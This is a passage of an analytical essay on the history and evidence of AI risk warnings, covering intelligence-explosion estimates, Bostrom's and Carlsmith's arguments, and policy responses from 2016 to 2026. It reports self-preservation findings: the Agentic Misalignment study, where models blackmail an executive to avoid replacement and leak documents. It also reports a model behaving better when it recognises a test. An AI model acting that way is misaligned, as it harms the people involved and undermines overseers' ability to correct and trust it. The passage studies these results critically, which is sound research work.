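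A tenfold speed-up would still be dramatic, since it would fit ten years of research into one. Researchers with almost unlimited AI labour might also find ways to learn more from each experiment, and more capable AI should bring in money for more chips. How far labour can replace experiments is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive. They suggest that companies could find out by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

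Bottlenecks could also limit growth to a short burst. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. A process that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double in efficiency. AI may also improve fastest at tasks where a program can check the answer, such as making code run faster, and much less at tasks that require judgement. Capability would then rise very rapidly on some tests without changing much of the economy. But Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow system might discover a method that improved AI more broadly.

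Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in ability. Researchers who studied chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding found that performance improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

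This is a fair reply to anyone who treats computing power as intelligence, but it depends heavily on the choice of scale. In the chess rating system, each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by following the whole loop, from better methods to more capable AI and back to better methods. They multiply the steps together, so a different scale for capability changes the size of the individual steps but not the product.

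People may also interrupt the process. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises forecasts in which society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local resistance in the first three months of 2026. If warnings helped provoke such resistance, they could be part of the reason the forecast fails.

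### What the measurements of 2026 found

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether p now exceeds b by multiplying three numbers. If the result were greater than 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration.

The first number is how much AI methods improve in response to more research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the authors set this at 1. The second is how much an improvement in methods raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They put this at 6.5, so a threefold improvement in methods is worth about 7 points. The third is how much each additional point adds to research effort, for which they had almost no direct evidence. For the product of the three numbers to exceed 1, the third would have to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent per point.

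Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, whereas 15 per cent per point would have produced a more than ninefold gain. In the simple model, p is therefore about six-tenths of b.

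The true figure for that period was probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the engineers overestimated, and labour is only one part of research. But 9 per cent is an average, and the benefit of each additional point appears to be rising. Two of the economists, writing for METR, call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

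Companies have also published their own figures. Anthropic said Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. In September, it reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Neither figure measures how much faster the research went. A model can write most of the code while people still spend just as long deciding what to build and checking whether it works.

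Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Two months later, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. METR's assessment took 11 weeks and used interviews, confidential research and results from unreleased models. METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the change to AI, but stressed that this number was uncertain. It found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle in the coming year, but said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training entirely by itself.

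Outsiders cannot fully check this result. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the study and removed the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. The company was also about to sell shares to the public. Even if the estimate is correct, it does not show that p exceeds b. AI tools could almost double the speed of a company's research once, without speeding it up further. An explosion would require the next generation of models to speed it up again, and by more, without more people or chips.

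OpenAI published its own figures on 18 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company estimated that its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The agents completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run on their own, but only 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

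OpenAI also asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those working on pre-training credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Good imagined a machine that designs its successor, but by this account people were still doing most of the designing. One researcher, however, had no confidence that people would stay ahead at producing ideas for much longer.

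Academic experiments come closer to a machine that improves itself, but on a much smaller scale. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave a model access to its own weights, a set of practice maths problems and tools for testing changes. In eight sessions the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But each session started from the original weights, so no improvement built on an earlier one. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Nobody outside the team had yet repeated the result. Wen's survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found that some systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making further ones. The studies do not yet show self-improvement that reliably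 accelerates.

Forecasts differ widely. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, how likely it was that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system capable of building its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting a different event, since an AI system might build its successor no faster than people could. METR's respondents also answered before most of the evidence from 2026 existed, and Anthropic profits when people believe its models are advancing quickly.

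## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the White House report of 2016

Hardly anyone saw Good's change of mind in 1998, but a warning from Bill Joy reached a large audience two years later. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He feared robots more intelligent than people, along with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). He argued that only large governments could build nuclear bombs, but far smaller groups might misuse the newer technologies. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. The inventor Ray Kurzweil asked in reply whether anyone would tell cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled because somebody might misuse the same technology. The legal scholar John McGinnis later argued that a ban on advanced AI would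 fail because developers could easily hide the work. Both men were attacking Joy's remedy, and the danger could be real even if that remedy was a bad one. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid went further and accused Joy of tunnel vision because his forecast left out how societies respond to new technology.

AI researchers examined such fears in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, convened a panel of computer scientists that met at Asilomar in California. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. When biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss genetic engineering, their field was advancing so fast that they had recently halted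 some of the research, whereas AI researchers openly found their own progress somewhat disappointing. Scepticism based on slow progress is reasonable only while progress stays slow. The panel suggested explaining to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. But it also wanted research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could estimate its likelihood.

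### Bostrom's argument

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which reached 17th place on The New York Times list of best-selling science books. Bostrom proposed an explanation for why a machine without feelings might resist shutdown, which Wiener and Good had not done.

Bostrom began by arguing that intelligence and goals can vary independently, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant, roughly, skill at finding means to an end, which does not determine the end itself. Improving a chess program makes it better at winning but does not change its goal. In principle, a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, including making as many paper clips as possible. The thesis concerns only what is possible, not how likely developers are to build such a machine.

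Bostrom then argued that machines with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue much the same instrumental goals. Suppose a machine's only final goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. If people switch it off or give it a different goal, it will not finish the proof, so it has reason to prevent either. Greater intelligence and more computers would improve its chances of success. A sufficiently capable machine might therefore resist shutdown, protect its goal and turn more and more of the Earth into computing equipment, without any hostility to people.

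Such a machine would also have a reason to behave well while people could still stop it, so good behaviour during testing would be weak evidence of how it would behave once it was powerful. Bostrom thought superintelligence would probably follow soon after human-level AI, leaving little time to correct a mistake, so he wanted researchers to solve the problem of control first. Samuel's reply to Wiener, that a machine has no will, does not answer this argument, because Bostrom assumes only that the machine is good at finding ways to reach its goal.

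### Carlsmith's six premises

Bostrom's argument has many steps, and a reader who doubts the conclusion may struggle to say which step is wrong. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI risk research, divided a similar argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and gave each a probability. He relied less than earlier writers on AI capabilities increasing very rapidly, so doubts about Good's intelligence explosion weaken his version less.

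Carlsmith considered the years up to 2070, partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. The systems he had in mind would outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering and persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones were true.

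Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises. Carlsmith (2023) published their median answers beside his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Timelines:** people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
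| **Incentives:** there are strong reasons to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| **Alignment difficulty:** systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| **High-impact failures:** some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
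| **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| **Catastrophe:** that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied together** | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) to get 0.051, which he rounded to 5 per cent. He called the estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

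Changing the probability of any one premise changes the total by the same proportion. If alignment difficulty rises from 40 to 80 per cent and the other numbers stay the same, the total doubles to 10.3 per cent, close to Carlsmith's later estimate. If alignment difficulty falls to 10 per cent, the total falls to 1.3 per cent. Replacing only Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment with the superforecasters' 5 per cent reduces the total to 0.6 per cent. Moderate changes also have a large combined effect when they all go in the same direction. Giving each premise a probability of 90 per cent produces a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe.

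The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the early premises. Their first three probabilities multiply to 42 per cent and his to 21, so they thought it twice as likely that people would be able to build powerful systems, would want to, and would find them hard to align. But they were far more confident than he was that the resulting failures would stay limited. Their figures still imply about a 10 per cent chance that misaligned AI will do at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, so a government that relied on them to dismiss talk of extinction would have a serious risk to prepare for.

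When the superforecasters estimated the overall risk directly, they put it at 1 per cent, about five times what their separate answers imply. Some critics think splitting an argument into many stages tends to make the final estimate too low. When estimating each premise, people may forget to assume that the earlier ones are true, or avoid giving numbers close to 100 per cent, and each error lowers the result. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to control very advanced AI, put the risk above 77 per cent. He argued that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right.

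When Carlsmith posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* online, a reader objected in a comment that a 5 per cent risk means being 95 per cent sure that no such disaster will happen, which the reader thought far too confident. But people are rightly more than 95 per cent confident that most imaginable disasters will not happen in a given period, so the objection works only for someone who already has reason to think this one is likely.

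### Would a machine really seek power?

Yann LeCun disputes the claim that intelligence leads to power-seeking, on which the arguments about alignment difficulty and high-impact failures both depend. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and some social animals also compete for rank. AI did not evolve that way, so they argued that it would have no such drives unless developers supplied them.

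This is a good reply to Butler's story of machines that take over, but Bostrom's argument does not require an instinct. In an online debate that year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave LeCun the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It cannot do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it does not care about its own existence. LeCun replied that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would not be foolish enough to give it a crude goal without safeguards. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether engineers would get the safeguards right, which is close to what Carlsmith was estimating under alignment difficulty.

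In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges the same two premises in more detail. He accepts that power would be useful for many goals, but a catastrophe would require AI systems to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is a much stronger claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An AI system with several goals might hold back in the same way.

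One reason it might not is that training can instil the wrong goals, as in the coin experiment. Thorstad agrees that this happens on a small scale. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. But many of the known examples come from very simple systems, and a misaligned goal, such as placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, need not be dangerous.

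Thorstad also considers Russell's example of a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, whether it would do this, and the reply was no, with sensible moral reasons. He concludes that language models are much less likely than older systems to take a badly worded goal literally.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most agents would seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which depends on counting possible rewards. In a simple example, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room from which it can choose among three others. If four different rewards are assigned to the four outcomes in every possible arrangement, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of them. In the rest,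 the agent does better by staying on. The theorem covers long sequences of choices, but the reasoning is similar, in that keeping more options open is usually better for the agent.

Thorstad replies that developers do not assign goals at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the fact that one could rearrange his values to make him prefer robbery does not mean he was lucky not to become a robber. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Counting outcomes, as the argument he is criticizing does, implies that most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. Engineers would then have an easy way to retire a dangerous machine, unless agents would not in fact choose Dreamland, in which case counting outcomes is a poor guide to how machines will behave.

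This is a convincing answer to the theorem, but it works less well against Russell's coffee robot. The robot has a reason to stay on because it has not finished its task, however many other outcomes there are. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is limited evidence, because it shows only how a model answers a question about a dilemma. The same model might behave differently as an agent with the means to act.

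### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

Anthropic tested this in *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to email at an invented company and, in most versions, a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. From the emails, each model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. The researchers did not suggest blackmail. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96 per cent of the time. The rate was 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

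Many models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then blackmailed someone anyway, so Thorstad cannot safely infer from GPT-4o's good answers that such a model would act well. In a companion scenario, models could leak confidential documents to a competitor. The leaks almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict with the company's plans. Bostrom's argument would broadly predict this result.

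Another result fits Bostrom's argument less well. Some models resorted to blackmail even when the researchers told them that the replacement would pursue the same goal. A machine that cared only about its goal would have no reason to resist a successor that shared it. Perhaps the models were imitating the many stories about threatened machines in their training data. Such imitation would still be dangerous in a real company, but it would be a different fault from the one Bostrom described and might need a different remedy.

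Critics said the scenario was contrived, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was artificial. The researchers had put the secret and the threat together in a small set of emails and ruled out gentler options, which may have hinted to the model that it was supposed to use the secret. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when scientists read too much into striking anecdotes.

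The models do not seem to have been merely playing along with a test. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55 per cent of runs when it wrote that it believed the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it believed it was being tested. If it had only been acting out a story for the researchers, one would expect more blackmail when it believed it was being tested, though a model's statements about its beliefs are not fully reliable.

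Later models did much better. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, hardly ever misbehaved in tests of this kind. But the model often recognised that it was being tested, and when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more often. A low score may therefore partly reflect skill at spotting tests, a difficulty Bostrom had predicted. The earlier experiment supports the claim that some models will harm people to avoid replacement. The harm involved is far smaller than the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's premise about high-impact failures, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are more relevant to that premise.

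### How scientists received the warning

None of this evidence existed when Bostrom's book came out, so its first readers could judge only the argument. Elon Musk wrote in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he said there should perhaps be some regulatory oversight. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Sam Altman called the book the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. In December 2015 Altman and Musk responded to the warning by helping to found OpenAI, another organisation that would build the technology.

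The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter in January 2015. Hawking and Musk signed it, as did LeCun and Horvitz. The letter called for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and on avoiding "potential pitfalls". It did not ask anyone to stop or regulate AI research, which helps explain why people who disagreed about Bostrom could all sign it. Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects.

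Opinion among AI researchers was also changing. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel he chaired with Horvitz had seen no urgent need for action and had felt that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their view, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, was not persuaded. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists him among the members of the 2008–09 panel. He said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is fair to the extent that nobody in 2015 knew how to build a superintelligence. But it assumes that people would have time to respond as the problem developed, as they would with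 overcrowding on Mars, and Bostrom argued that a superintelligence might not give them that time.

In September 2016 a Stanford University project published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, which found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The panel of 17 experts wrote that nobody had developed machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to in the near future. Five of the panelists, including the chair, Peter Stone, had also served on the AAAI panel.

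### Why the White House put the warning aside

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held public workshops on AI in 2016, including one on safety and control, and received 161 written submissions. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces several of them. AAAI, a professional society, told the officials that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom had described it, and that successes at narrow tasks had misled the public. The Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI said superintelligence was decades away and might be unachievable. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, said officials should not use alarming language about a risk that nobody could quantify.

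The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, argued that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. This argument fails against Bostrom for the same reason as Samuel's reply. AAAI took part of the danger seriously. It asked for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. Wiener had raised the problem of speed in 1959.

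On 12 October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report described the warnings of an intelligence explosion and possible human extinction, but the council's technology committee concluded that these long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

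The officials' main reason was that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should tackle existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. Engineers who learned to make current systems reliable would be better prepared for more powerful ones. Following this advice would waste little if Bostrom was wrong, and would give the government a start on the problem if he was right.

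The officials also had good reasons to distrust predictions. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. One review of technology forecasts found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than coin flips. Another review covered 95 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which placed human-level AI about twenty years ahead. The officials accepted the view, which they attributed to private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away.

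Holding back research would also have delayed the benefits that the officials expected from AI, such as help with medical diagnosis and fewer deaths on the roads. The president's chief economist said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. The officials would also have struggled to write a useful rule. Nobody in 2016 knew how a superintelligence would work, and a law based on the best systems of the time, which played Go or labelled photographs, might have been a poor fit for the later language models.

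The case was weaker on timing. In the covering letter, two senior officials said that AI was very unlikely to match or exceed people's general abilities within 20 years, or by 2036. But the report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, but "very unlikely" sounds much too confident beside the survey. The officials had better grounds for calling the survey highly uncertain, but that uncertainty meant general AI might arrive earlier as well as later.

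The claim that the same policies would suit both cases was reasonable in 2016, but it would hold only while dangerous systems were a long way off. If one might be close, a government might want to slow its development, inspect it before release or limit who could run it. Ordinary concerns about privacy or unreliable software would not lead to any of those measures. The officials needed a way to tell when the two cases needed different policies.

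The White House report proposed that a federal subcommittee monitor milestones in AI and report to senior officials. The government would also track other governments' progress, and companies would keep it informed of theirs. Researchers at the workshops had suggested three kinds of milestone: success at broader and less structured tasks, a single method that replaced many specialised ones, and the ability to transfer learning from one task to another. The report's example of transfer was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. A single frontier model can now do all three of these language tasks, but no household robot yet matches a person at the full range of cleaning, the report's example of a broad task.

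President Barack Obama also counted on the chance of early warning. He told *Wired* that there was some prudence in looking for signs of general intelligence, and that if it was coming over three or five decades, later generations would see it and work out what to do. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. Most basic AI research was still public, the officials noted, but competition might weaken this plan by making companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor. In 2026, for example, Anthropic removed evidence from METR's study.

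Few of the people giving the warning asked for more than this in 2016. Bostrom's institute at Oxford recommended four research topics to the White House, including how to ensure that people can interrupt an AI system and how to supervise systems that act with little feedback. MIRI called the resulting report "very promising". But Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the officials had underestimated the technology and so made weak recommendations about transparency.

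On the four tests of a heeded warning, the administration had noticed this one and accepted that the danger was possible, but not that it was urgent. It also took limited action through a companion research plan, which made the safety and security of AI one of its main strategies and covered long-term safety. But the plan could only guide agencies' spending, and Obama left office about three months later, so most of the follow-up was left to his successor.

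### The British parliamentary reports

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on the same day as the White House report. The committee thought the field was too young for rules covering every sector, but wanted careful examination of the ethical, legal and social questions to begin at once. It recommended a standing commission on AI for this work, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science.

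A House of Lords committee returned to the subject in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (2018). It complained that popular depictions of AI were far removed from a more mundane reality, and concluded that a general law on AI would be inappropriate at that stage because existing regulators were best placed to judge AI's effects in their own sectors. A medical regulator knows more about faulty diagnoses than a new AI agency would, but loss of control of a general-purpose system does not belong to any one sector, so no existing regulator would clearly have been responsible for preventing it.

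The Lords committee also proposed five principles for a voluntary code. One was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. This rules out deliberately giving a machine that power, but does not cover Bostrom's case, in which the machine acquires it while pursuing some other goal.

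## The open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

Obama's officials had expected to see general AI coming over a period of decades. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. By the end of that month, people who had worried about runaway AI for years were asking governments and companies to stop, and this time they got a quick response.

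### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the mild open letter of 2015, dated its new one 22 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It argued that the labs were in an out-of-control race and should use the time to agree on safety rules. OpenAI had said that labs might at some point need independent review and a limit on the growth of computing power. The institute replied that this point had come, and asked for a pause that outsiders could verify. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that products already on the market and most AI research could carry on.

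The signatories also wanted governments to set up new regulators, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research, as Fortune (2023) reported. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, in March. No leading lab announced a pause. A company that stopped alone would have lost its lead without reducing the danger much, so each had a reason to wait for the others.

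Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, did not sign because he thought the letter's demands were too weak. In an article for *Time* on 29 March, he wrote that building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* cites his most notorious proposal, that governments should be willing to use air strikes to destroy data centres that broke the limits. Many readers remembered only the air strikes, although he was describing how states might enforce an agreement.

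The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News read Yudkowsky's prediction aloud at the White House press briefing and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that it did not sound good. People in the room laughed, and Jean-Pierre joked about Doocy's delivery. She then said that the administration was working on a coherent federal approach to the risks and opportunities of AI, and this turned out to be true. The room was laughing at the most extreme version of the warning, a day after it appeared, so the laughter is weak evidence for the common claim that nobody listened.

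On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His research on neural networks had helped make frontier AI possible, and he was then the most cited researcher in computer and cognitive science, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025). He had once thought that machines cleverer than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer did. He had not signed the March letter, but he said that labs should not build bigger systems until they knew whether they could control them. Google kept building them, but his departure made it much harder to dismiss the fear as one held by people outside the field, which is how the AAAI panel had seen it in 2009.

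On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Dan Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence warning. Its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The organisers kept it short because they thought experts found it hard to voice their gravest concerns. Its brevity meant that people who opposed a pause could sign it, but also that governments could fully agree with it without acting.

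Within two weeks, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the world must take the warnings seriously. He proposed several steps towards global governance of AI, and Fisher and Severini describe them as a direct response to the statement.

### The American order and the Bletchley Declaration

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the government and hand over the results of its safety tests. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4, so the threshold was roughly five times higher and probably covered no model then on sale. Like the March letter, the order focused on systems beyond GPT-4, but it required companies to report the training instead of stopping it. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade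 human control by deception. Bostrom had described this danger, and officials in 2016 had thought it should have little effect on policy. Because the order was not a law passed by Congress, the next president could revoke it, and Donald Trump did so in January 2025.

On 1 and 2 November the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held a summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had talked about intelligent machines during the war. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and mentioned problems of control and alignment. They promised to study the risks together and to meet again in South Korea and France, but did not agree to limit what companies could build.

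Leading companies and a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, also agreed that governments should help test new models before release, though the testing was voluntary. Sunak had said a week earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it made little sense to write laws for something people did not yet understand. American officials gave a similar reason in 2016, but Sunak's government funded an institute to improve that understanding.

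By the end of 2023, governments had accepted that the danger was possible and had responded to the warning with reporting, testing and research, but not with the halt that some people had asked for. Whether these milder measures reduced the danger is a separate question.

### How much weight expert testimony can bear

Guterres had pointed out that the alarm was loudest among the people who designed the technology. Most of us cannot judge a neural network, so we rely on those who can, as we rely on engineers to tell us whether a bridge is safe. But engineers have seen many bridges stand and some fall, whereas no one has observed a superintelligence, and knowing how today's models work is only a partial guide to how one would behave.

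Fisher and Severini argue that experts disagree about the future of AI largely because they hold different views of history and of how technology changes. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, adding that he is "mildly depressed". The podcast guests Koçak and colleagues studied seldom disagreed about current facts. If so, knowing how models work only partly qualifies an expert to forecast AI's future, and this applies to LeCun's confidence as much as to Hinton's fear.

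Some critics think the warnings are self-serving. The investor Marc Andreessen said company heads might want rules that would protect them from new competitors. That motive is a reason to discount what Sam Altman says about regulation, but it hardly explains the warnings from Hinton, who gave up a job at Google, or Bengio, a university professor. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so his own view may also be self-serving.

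A long list of signatures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the signatories have read the same books and one another's work. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) prompted 241 language models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similar loss of power. The median estimate was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than among human researchers. Kauk thinks these estimates probably repeat published ones, and it would be absurd to count the models as 241 more experts. People also repeat one another's views, though to a lesser degree.

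In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Such testimony is good evidence that the danger is not a fantasy of people who have never built an AI system, but it is poor evidence for any exact number, and governments cannot use it to judge whether a pause would work.

### Why researchers' estimates are quoted as both 5 and 10 per cent

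A survey can at least invite everyone in a field, including people who disagree with the open letters. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2022 it contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 17 per cent replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the larger survey of 2023, which 2,778 researchers answered, a response rate of 15 per cent.

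The general question was how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered this version in 2023, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. According to Kauk, the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

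AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that the researchers sent 19,874 invitations, received replies from 10 per cent and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

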